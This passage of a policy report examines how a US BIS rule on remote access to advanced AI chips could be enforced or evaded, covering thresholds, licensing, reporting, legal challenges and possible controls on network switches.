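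The hardest case is a customer that rents chips from several unrelated companies and connects them with its own software. With 757 H100s from each of ten providers, it could do the Llama run's computation in about five months, or seven and a half if separate training reduced efficiency as much as Epoch AI's trend suggests. The ten sites might count as digitally linked, but each provider would have records only of its own share, which is below the threshold, so BIS would have to combine all ten providers' records to enforce the rule.

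It is also unclear whether a data centre has to add up the computing power of all its covered customers. Katten describes the threshold as computing power for "a" company, while WilmerHale and Holland & Knight write "companies". If the total counts, two customers with 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold even if they never worked together.

### How could BIS enforce the rule?

BIS relies mainly on companies wanting to keep buying American chips. A seller has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide these, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. A data centre can therefore lose its supply of chips by refusing to answer questions, even though a site may lose nothing by refusing inspectors.

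The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts using them to provide restricted access, the change counts as a new transfer that needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Sellers that deliver chips without a licence must tell buyers about this requirement. Data centres that already served covered companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

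Most chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, whatever their intended use, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt, but their suppliers must report the type, number and TPP of the chips every month. BIS could compare these reports with the capacity that data centres say they rent out.

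Companies that help others evade the rule risk being added to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. The threat is serious for a data centre that needs new chips every year, but it matters less to an owner who already has enough chips or to a state that expects to be cut off anyway.

On-site inspection has become less prominent in US export law. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a programme that approved trusted foreign data centres in advance. These data centres had to provide a customer list, submit regular reports and accept inspections, according to Capacity Media's *What is the impact of export control regulations on US data centres?* The November rule abolished the programme for data centres, according to Holland & Knight. BIS could still make inspections a condition of individual licences, but Legal 500's *‘AI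 Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained how it will judge applications.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. If a court decided that BIS needs such a law, it could strike down the rule on remote access and leave the older controls on shipping chips in place.

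### Could export law cover the network equipment?

The November rule covers AI chips, the computers that contain them and related products. It therefore covers a complete NVL72 rack, including its NVLink switches. An Ethernet switch or network card sold separately contains no AI chip, so the rule doesn't appear to cover it.

An older entry on the US control list, 4A003.g, comes closer. It covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second (16 Gb/s). But it exempts "network access controllers", which probably include most network cards, and a general-purpose Ethernet switch may not count as specially designed for this purpose.

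BIS could write a broader control and has legal tools to extend it abroad. The November rule already covers foreign-made products that contain controlled American chips, however small the American share of the product. A similar rule for switch chips could cover a Taiwanese switch with a Broadcom chip, but it would not stop Huawei from supplying builders in China.

The greater difficulty is deciding which switches to control. If BIS restricted only switches with ports of 400 Gb/s or more, a builder could use 100 Gb/s links between pods, and the Llama run would slow only slightly. Low-communication training needs even less bandwidth, and a rule strict enough to prevent it would have to cover the switches that offices, schools and hospitals use.

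Controls on the fastest switches could still be useful. They would delay a builder who wanted a full-speed network, and inspectors would know from the sales records where to look for one.
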